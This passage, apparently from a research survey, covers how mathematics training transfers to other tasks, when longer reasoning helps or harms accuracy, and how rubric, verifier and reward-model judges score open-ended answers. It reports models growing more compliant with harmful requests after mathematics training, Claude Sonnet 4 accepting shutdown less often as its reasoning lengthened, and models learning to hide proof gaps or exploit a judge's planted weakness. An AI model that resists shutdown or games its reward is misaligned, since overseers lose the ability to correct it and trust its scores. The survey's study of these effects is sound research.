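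Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how this narrowing could help with some tasks and harm others. In it, a language model first chooses a strategy and then uses it to write an answer. Training raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems, and the change carries over to other tasks with similar internal representations. If training continues to its limit, the probability of choosing a suitable strategy for a new task becomes

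P_after = P_before(S and V) / P_before(S).

Here S is the set of strategies that training favours for the task, V is the set that would actually work, and "S and V" means the strategies in both. Suppose a base model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B. The probability of C falls to zero, and A and B keep their relative sizes:

| Strategy the new task needs | Before training | After training |
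|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

The same mathematics training therefore improves performance on a task that needs B and makes a task that needs C impossible. It could have the opposite effect on a model that initially prefers other strategies or represents the tasks differently. Coverage can also rise or fall without the model learning a new strategy.

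The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The model chooses from a fixed set of strategies, and its internal representation of each problem does not change during training.
- The training problems have representations that do not overlap with one another, and the model can learn to answer all of them correctly.
- Training runs to its limit, with a penalty for moving away from the base model that shrinks towards zero but never disappears.
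- In this example, a suitable strategy always produces the right answer. More generally, the model's skill at carrying out each strategy on the new task stays the same.

A and B must also have exactly equal support from the training problems. If A worked on slightly more of the relevant problems, B's probability would eventually fall to zero too under the formula. Real training stops long before this, so the changes are less extreme. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C on a training problem have moved from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04. If a new task has the same starting probabilities and half the change carries over (an overlap of 0.5 in the theory), C falls only from 0.2 to about 0.09.

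In this model, SFT harms performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning does, because it reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used A, the student would get worse at tasks that need B, even though B also worked on the training problems. Reinforcement learning would reward both. This is another reason why imitating a teacher tends to cause more forgetting, and why a teacher similar to the student should cause less.

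The theory explains the mixed results, but it would also fit many others. To predict whether mathematics training will help with tool use, a researcher would need to know which strategies tool use requires and how much it overlaps with the training problems, and nobody can yet read either directly from a large model. Cheng and colleagues tried forecasting from past scores instead, fitting curves to the first 200 training steps to predict the next 150. Their predictions worked well for mathematics, the training subject, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

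### Effects on refusing harmful requests

Training on mathematics can also change a model's dispositions, such as its willingness to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long mathematics solutions made models more likely to comply with such requests. The models' reasoning included justifications for answering, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions contained only the final explanation. Since the mathematics was the same in both cases, learning to reason at length seems to have caused most of the increase in compliance, perhaps because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to produce a justification.

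Reinforcement learning on mathematics had a similar but milder effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. On WildGuardTest, which measures whether a model refuses when it should, Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. Neither model saw harmful requests during this training. Developers who add reasoning to a model therefore have to retest its safety, even if they train it only on mathematics.

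### From small models to frontier models

It is unclear how transfer changes with model size. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the same solutions and found that stronger models gained more in other subjects. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that had already received other training, and found that larger models gained more in the subjects they trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. Both findings may be right, since the studies used different training methods and starting models. Neither team tested a model close to the size of R1.

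Frontier developers have little reason to train on mathematics alone. R1's training also covered programming, science, logic and general requests. In such a mixture, a strategy that is useless in algebra can still earn rewards on other tasks. Developers can also test for forgetting during training and add more problems of any kind the model gets worse at. The losses seen in small models trained on one subject are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model will forget.

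The same mixture makes transfer harder to demonstrate. If a frontier model does well on legal questions, it may have carried over skills from mathematics, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of legal questions. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they don't know what the training included. The difference matters for tasks that no developer has thought to include, because those are the tasks in paid work where transfer would be valuable. A developer could measure transfer by leaving one subject out of the reinforcement learning and comparing the result with a model trained on everything, but that would require a second expensive training run.

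## Where longer reasoning helps, stops helping or does harm

A user cannot retrain a model but can often make it reason for longer. Longer reasoning by the same model greatly improves accuracy on problems with many steps that build on one another, such as competition mathematics. It makes little difference on many other tasks, and on some it turns right answers into wrong ones.

### Which tasks benefit

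In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with immediate answers. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

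Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were almost zero on commonsense questions and on reading comprehension from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. Planning an open-ended response before writing it helped only slightly.

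The subject of a question only partly predicts whether reasoning will help. A test of legal argument, for example, was among the exceptions with large gains. Reasoning seems to help when the answer depends on intermediate results. Sprague and colleagues separated setting up a problem from working it out, and found that the chain of thought helped mainly with the working out, but that a conventional solver program did that part even better.

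Those models had mostly learned to reason aloud from prompts and ordinary training. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, made a similar comparison with models trained to reason, including several that answer questions about images. They forced each model to answer immediately, then let it reason as usual. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3, tested on text, and MM-Eureka, tested on images.

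| Test | Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Qwen3 | 37.0 | 55.8 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | MM-Eureka | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | MM-Eureka | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| MMStar (general questions about images) | MM-Eureka | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | MM-Eureka | 82.1 | 82.8 |

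The gains are again largest where the model has the most to work out. On AI2D, MM-Eureka got about 18% of the questions wrong when it answered immediately, so it had room to improve, but reasoning added less than a point. The gain on GPQA shows that reasoning can help outside pure mathematics, although many science questions also involve calculation. Making a model trained to reason answer immediately may understate what it could do without reasoning, which would exaggerate all the gains.

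Long reasoning has less of an advantage when models are compared at the same total number of tokens, because a model that answers briefly can make more attempts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its counterpart V3. With equal token totals on MATH-500, the short-answer models solved about as many problems at least once as the reasoning models did. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 contest. This pattern could mean that reasoning matters more on harder problems, or that all the models had memorised more of the older ones. People scored better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 contest was not harder and makes memorisation more difficult to rule out.

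### Tasks on which accuracy falls

In inverse scaling, performance gets worse as some resource increases. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to look for it in nine reasoning models: three Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series, and the open models R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Their main tasks were of three kinds:

- **Counting with distractions.** A question such as how many fruits you have, given an apple and an orange, also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always 2.
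- **Predicting grades.** The model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress, some of which have little to do with grades.
- **Logic grids.** The model uses a list of clues to work out, for example, which person lives in which position.

The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The controlled version used a token budget or the model's effort setting to request more or less reasoning. The natural version gave no instruction about length and compared shorter with longer answers among five sampled for each question. The natural version is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because a model that is already going wrong may write more as a result. The controlled version comes closer to testing whether the extra length causes the errors.

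On the counting questions with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was code. R1's accuracy did not decline on the mathematical version when the researchers set its reasoning budget. Without a set budget, and with five distractions, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distraction was code, it started from a lower accuracy and improved with more reasoning effort.

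Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and o3-mini less accurate at predicting grades, but it made Qwen3-32B more accurate. On the logic grids, all three models that Gema and colleagues examined most closely did worse in their longer answers when no reasoning budget was set, and R1 declined the most. As set budgets grew, R1 still declined, o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error, and Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered. The largest grids need about 6,400 tokens and the models had 16,000 for reasoning, so running out of tokens does not explain the failures.

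The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about their own behaviour. As their reasoning lengthened, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most results on the other questions of this kind were flat or noisy, so the fall is evidence only about Sonnet 4 on this test.

Gema and colleagues built their tasks to provoke failure, and found no such decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

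### Right answers that a model abandons

When longer reasoning lowers average accuracy, it may still correct some answers while spoiling others. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to count both kinds of change in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1 and a distilled version of R1, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they controlled the length of the reasoning by adding "Wait" to extend it or by cutting it off. They recorded the answer every 500 tokens up to 16,000.

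The distilled R1's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

However, their counts cannot all be correct. From 8,000 tokens onwards they list 43 changes to a right answer and 61 to a wrong one, which would lower the score by 18 problems out of 60, or 30 points, yet accuracy rose by about a point over that range. Counting from 1,000 tokens, the changes give a net gain of 111 problems, but the test has only 60. The final decline of 0.9 points is about half a problem. The study is reasonable evidence that the gains flatten out, but weak evidence for where longer reasoning becomes harmful.

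The paper's analysis of individual answers is more useful. It covers 80 cases in which the distilled R1 changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, for example, it reached the correct total of 220, wrote that it might have overcounted, and changed the total to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second method and made a mistake. In the remaining 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused.

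Caldarella and colleagues distinguished this kind of harm from wasted reasoning. They split each chain of thought into lines and made the model answer before the first line and after every line. They call any reasoning after a correct answer "verbose" overthinking if the final answer is still correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

On GPQA, Qwen3 wrote an average of 125.5 lines per question and finished with the right answer on 55.8% of questions. On another 22.1%, it reached the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. If it had always stopped when it had the right answer, its accuracy would have risen to 77.9% and its average length would have fallen to 28.9 lines. InternS1, another text model, reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one on 20.3% of questions. The average for models that answered questions about images was about 10%.

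Nobody could achieve the 77.9% in practice, because that would require knowing the right answer in advance. The figure also includes lucky guesses, since Qwen3 had more than 100 lines in which to guess the right option.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should have the greatest effect on multiple-choice questions, but they found more harmful overthinking on open questions, where the model had to supply its own answer. It affected 24% of the open questions the model solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is a good argument that guessing isn't the whole explanation. But the open questions may also have been harder, which would give the models more chances to find the right answer and then lose it. The 22.1% is most safely treated as an upper limit on what better stopping could recover.

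Another model classified the error in 4,842 of the harmful cases, all from questions with images. Most involved misreading the image or drawing a conclusion that did not follow, and few involved calculation. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

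### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues made the best-known claim about the limits of longer reasoning, which is that reasoning models fail completely once a problem passes a certain level of complexity. They tested models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and used a program to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
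| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

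Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

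As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When they were given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and only had to carry out the steps, they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiments were at fault. Its clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-person boat the team had used. The team had still marked models wrong for not solving those puzzles. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle with a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs, so a boat for three can take at most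 five pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about output limits is weaker. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the lists for the larger puzzles could not fit within the limit. The revised paper drops the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But a list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cites one that wrote that it was doing this. That can't explain most of the failures, because models typically made their first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle after about 40 moves, and shortening a correct solution would not produce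 an illegal move.

A more serious objection is that small errors accumulate, as they do over repeated calls in a harness. With an independent 1% chance of error on each move, a model would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Accuracy can therefore appear to collapse suddenly even if the model remains equally good at choosing each move.

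Shojaee and colleagues responded to a version of this argument by removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens, and the collapse remained. But a model that always writes its most probable token can still get one move in a hundred wrong. Their River Crossing results are stronger evidence against the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, and no single error rate per move fits both results. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

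Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They wrote one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, and he describes their accuracy as very high, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is little evidence of reasoning. Both points are fair. The models could write out a general method but could not reliably carry it out move by move, much as a person who can explain long division might still get a 200-digit example wrong.

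In a later experiment, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time and showed it the position after each move (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*). This did not delay the collapse, so having to write the whole solution in one answer cannot be the only cause.

Letting models run code helped much more. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two newer frontier models, which it calls Sol and Opus, on problems about circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all 10 problems at the shallowest depth and Opus solved 6, but the accuracy of both collapsed on deeper circuits. With code execution, both solved all 10 of the shallowest problems, and their accuracy fell much less on deeper ones.

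The original claim still holds in part. Reasoning models become unreliable when they have to carry out a long exact procedure in text, even if they know the procedure, and they do not make full use of the tokens available. Newer models get further before they fail, but they still fail. The experiments do not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, and the weakness matters little where a model can write a program to do the work. It matters more in tasks such as a long legal analysis, where an early mistake can be just as damaging and there is no program to run.

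### Why extra reasoning fails

Reasoning can't supply a fact that is neither in the question nor in what the model has learned. In the grade-prediction task, for example, the best single guide to a student's grade was the number of hours studied, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which it could plausibly link to grades. Gema and colleagues also tested the models with a few examples of real students and their grades, which gave evidence of how much each factor mattered. With these examples, the models' predictions improved, and longer reasoning stopped doing harm for nearly all of them.

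Another cause is that later steps build on earlier mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning off, that attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 was illegal, and the model continued as if it had been allowed. After 40 more moves it wrote that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. *LEAD* (2026) limits this kind of damage with a set-up in which the model is given only the current position and writes one move and its result. This helps only if the recorded position is correct, just as the notes that a harness saves help only if they are correct.

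Irrelevant details do more harm when a model can reason for longer. In the counting task, the simple answer often appeared partway through the models' reasoning, which then returned to the distractions, apparently to use every detail in the question. Familiar wording can have the same effect. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resembled famous paradoxes but had trivial answers. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models treated it as the birthday problem and began the complicated calculation that problem usually requires. On these questions, adding irrelevant sentences improved o3's accuracy, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

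The last cause is that the model has no reliable signal for when to stop. In its shortest answers on the logic grids, the model worked through the clues in order, while in its longest it tested many possibilities and kept questioning sound deductions. Checking helps when an answer is wrong, as in the AIME problem where a "Wait" led the model to correct a double-counted solution. But always identifying which answers need checking would require most of the information that the check is meant to provide.

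### Whether adaptive effort reduces the harm

A simple way to adapt the length of reasoning is to stop once the answer stops changing. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on models that answer questions about images. When they stopped the reasoning after the answer had stayed the same for five lines, the average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 lines and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged lines cut the length to 5.1 lines and accuracy to 63.2%. Stopping early removed a lot of unnecessary reasoning, but it prevented more changes from a wrong answer to a right one than from a right answer to a wrong one.

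The paper also reports that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-line rule, but this figure is doubtful, and the loss of accuracy is safer evidence. Accuracy and the harm rate should add up to the share of questions on which the model was ever right. That share rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the rule, but cutting the same answers short could not increase it.

Zhou and colleagues used warning signs, such as repeated changes of answer, to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. They report keeping 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation, so this method too saves computation but does not improve accuracy.

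Developers can instead train a model to choose how much to reason. DualMind-VLM, an open model that decides whether a question needs reasoning, wrote 11.2 lines on average, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages longer reasoning. It also had a lower rate of harmful overthinking (8.6% compared with 11.1%). But it was less likely to reach the right answer at any point (74.9% compared with 77.7%), so the two models finished with almost the same accuracy. Their training also differs in other ways.

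The effort settings on current commercial models should reduce waste in the same way, since a user can choose a low setting for simple requests. They may not prevent harm, because a setting influences how much a model writes but gives it no new information about which of its intermediate answers is right. Letting models choose how long to reason didn't solve this in 2025 either. The decline on the logic grids was more consistent when the models set their own length than when Gema and colleagues set it.

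If a newer model got the same scores with less reasoning, that would show only that it wastes less. To find out whether its reasoning also does less harm, researchers would have to record how often the model reaches a right answer and then abandons it. This is difficult for outside researchers when a developer shows only a summary of the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

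## Rewards for tasks without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score an arithmetic problem by checking the answer, but it can't check whether an essay is good. Two good essays on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is no correct text to compare them with. A discussion of a diagnosis has to be accurate, complete, clear and suitably cautious, and improving one of these can make another worse. It may take years to find out whether a business plan works, and luck may decide the outcome.

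For tasks without a checkable answer, developers usually get the reward from a second model. This model may compare the response with a reference answer, predict how much people would like it, check it against a list of criteria or grade it as a proof. All of these judges make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

### Comparing answers with a reference

Many questions outside mathematics have a definite answer, but a simple program cannot recognise it. For example, if the reference answer is "demand falls by a tenth", "people buy 10% less" is also right. A model verifier is a language model used to check whether a response's final answer matches the reference answer, given the question.

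General-Reasoner, a 2025 project, applied this method to questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering but also business, economics and history. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the project trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 230,000 questions and used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They use the same verifier in their own work, scoring a response 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it has no identifiable final answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a ten-point gain for General-Reasoner on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam.

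A model verifier can accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one, and it does not check the reasoning. It also needs a short reference answer, so it can grade answers to "By how much does demand fall?" but not to "How should this shop respond?"

### Reward models

A reward model needs no reference answer, so it can score a response to any request. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In the standard method, the scores r_A and r_B imply a probability that people prefer response A:

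P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

A reward model's scores reflect whatever influenced the human comparisons it was trained on, including features that have little to do with quality. Gunjal and colleagues note that length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the comparisons tend to affect the scores. If those people did not check the facts, a confident mistake may score higher than a cautious correct answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Leo Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

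### Scoring a response with a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write a separate list of criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A second model, GPT-4o mini, decided whether a response met each criterion. The reward is

r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. With only one criterion, a match with the correct answer, this is the same as RLVR.

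One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table shows rubric scores for four invented responses, using the weights from the experiments.

- A only recommends 150 mEq.
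- B also shows the calculation and explains the danger.
- C is the same as B, but also repeats the patient's details from the question and calls the acidosis severe.
- D recommends all 780 mEq, with the calculation, the patient's details, the remark about severity and a stock warning about correcting too fast.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
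| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

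C scores 0.19 higher than B because it repeats information the doctor already has. D recommends more than five times the reference dose but still scores far higher than A, which recommends the correct dose. A false statement about some other drug would not lower the score, because no criterion covers it.

GRPO can greatly magnify a small difference like the one between B and C. If four of eight attempts resemble B and four resemble C, dividing by the standard deviation gives the B-like attempts an advantage of −1 and the C-like attempts +1, the same as for four wrong and four right answers to a mathematics problem.

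Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up fixed weights, though it makes scores harder to explain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
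| Overall rating only | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics and reference answers both helped. HealthBench favours training with rubrics because its scoring uses rubrics. The best rubric method beat training on an overall rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

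Models trained with model-written rubrics did as well here as those trained with human-written ones. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap in quality between the two kinds of rubric, but the findings are compatible because the benchmark compared the rubrics rather than the models trained with them. Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating which mistakes matter.

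### Graders for whole proofs

Checking the final answer is not enough to grade a proof, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the company trained a model to read a whole proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek then trained a second model to write proofs, using these scores as part of its reward.

A grader can reach the right score for an invented reason, for example by rejecting a bad proof over a fault it does not contain. DeepSeek therefore trained a model to check whether the faults a grader reports are real. This makes the grader more trustworthy but, unlike a Lean check of the formal statement, does not guarantee that a proof is correct. A proof-writing model can still learn to hide gaps in places the grader tends to miss.

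Similar methods can improve training on problems that do have a final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the answer is right.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Training on mathematics with a checker differs from training on chat with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm. Each copy trained on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics problems, General-Reasoner's web questions or ordinary chat requests. Its rewards came from a program that checked the answer, General-Reasoner's verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was given no reference answer.

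| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
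| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns show win rates on tests of open-ended requests, in which a judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval's win rate is adjusted for length.

Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. The difference of 0.6 points is three problems out of 500, and is smaller than the 2-point difference between two runs of another configuration with different random seeds. Mathematics training, which used a checker, kept a small lead on the harder AIME problems.

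On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model won 61.2% of comparisons, and the model trained on mathematics with a checker won 29.9%. Most of this difference required changing both the prompts and the reward. On mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points, presumably because solutions to mathematics problems differ little in ways that matter to a chat user. On web questions, the same change added 12.7 points. More checkable questions are unlikely to close the gap, since General-Reasoner's own model was trained on 46 times as many and won only 30.3% of comparisons.

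The reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning from human preferences, which would explain how chat training improved mathematics. But very little training may be enough to bring out mathematical skill that Qwen already has. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4%. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts added less than 3 points on MATH500 but raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.8% to 61.2%. Random rewards have also improved some Qwen models on MATH500. Yin and colleagues show that formatting doesn't account for all of the gain, since the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, but this doesn't show where the better reasoning came from.

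Part of the improvement in chat also probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. After mathematics training with a checker, its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5% to 64.2%, and the share of its responses that ran to the length limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2%.

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained the model first on mathematics with a checker, then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone, but its AlpacaEval score of 48.8% was lower than with chat training alone.

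The main comparison gave similar results with Qwen3-8B-Base. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat training again did best on open-ended requests, but no method improved MATH500 by more than about 4 points. All these models answered without extended reasoning. Training allowed at most 3,072 tokens, and the typical MATH500 answer was about 500 tokens long. R1-Zero's responses, by contrast, grew to thousands of tokens. A checker might matter more for long solutions, where a reward model has more chances to miss a mistake.

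The judges were also models, and they may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 21.9% for chat training and 8.9% for mathematics training. The ranking stayed the same, but the absolute scores evidently depend heavily on the judge.

### Reasoning before a chat reply

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether a model gives better chat replies if it learns to reason first. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a plan followed by a reply. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model that scored only the reply. For comparison, they trained matching models to reply immediately.

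With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the score on AlpacaEval from 45.6 to 58.7 and on WildBench, another test of responses to user requests, from 42.0 to 50.4. It made little difference to creative writing (83.6 to 84.3) and slightly lowered a general-knowledge score (71.7 to 70.0). Earlier experiments that merely prompted models to plan had found only slight benefits for open-ended writing. After this training, the model listed the user's constraints, grouped its ideas and revised earlier parts of the plan. It used more tokens than the model that replied immediately, so the comparison does not show an improvement at equal computation.

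Reasoning learned on mathematics was much less useful for chat. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 averaged 19.9 on four tests of chat and creative writing, while the Llama-3.1-8B base model averaged 46.8 after Bhaskar and colleagues trained it. The two models' training also differed in other ways.

The quality of the reward model mattered more than whether the language model reasoned. With a weaker reward model, the average chat score of the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35.4 to 14.8. A stronger one raised it to 39.0, but the general-knowledge score dropped from 61.7 to 47.7, so the judge's score alone can miss a serious loss in other abilities.

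The best 8-billion-parameter model also outscored GPT-4o on WildBench, by 50.4 to 46.2. It is unlikely to be the more useful assistant overall, so some of its score probably comes from learning what judges like. Bhaskar and colleagues also had people compare responses, and they preferred those of a reasoning model to those of its counterpart that replied immediately. This is better evidence that reasoning helped, though we can infer little from it about specialist work such as diagnosis.

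### How training exploits the judge

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can learn to raise the judge's score without doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving a judge a known weakness, adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four such features on two sets of tasks, and Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the weakness in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

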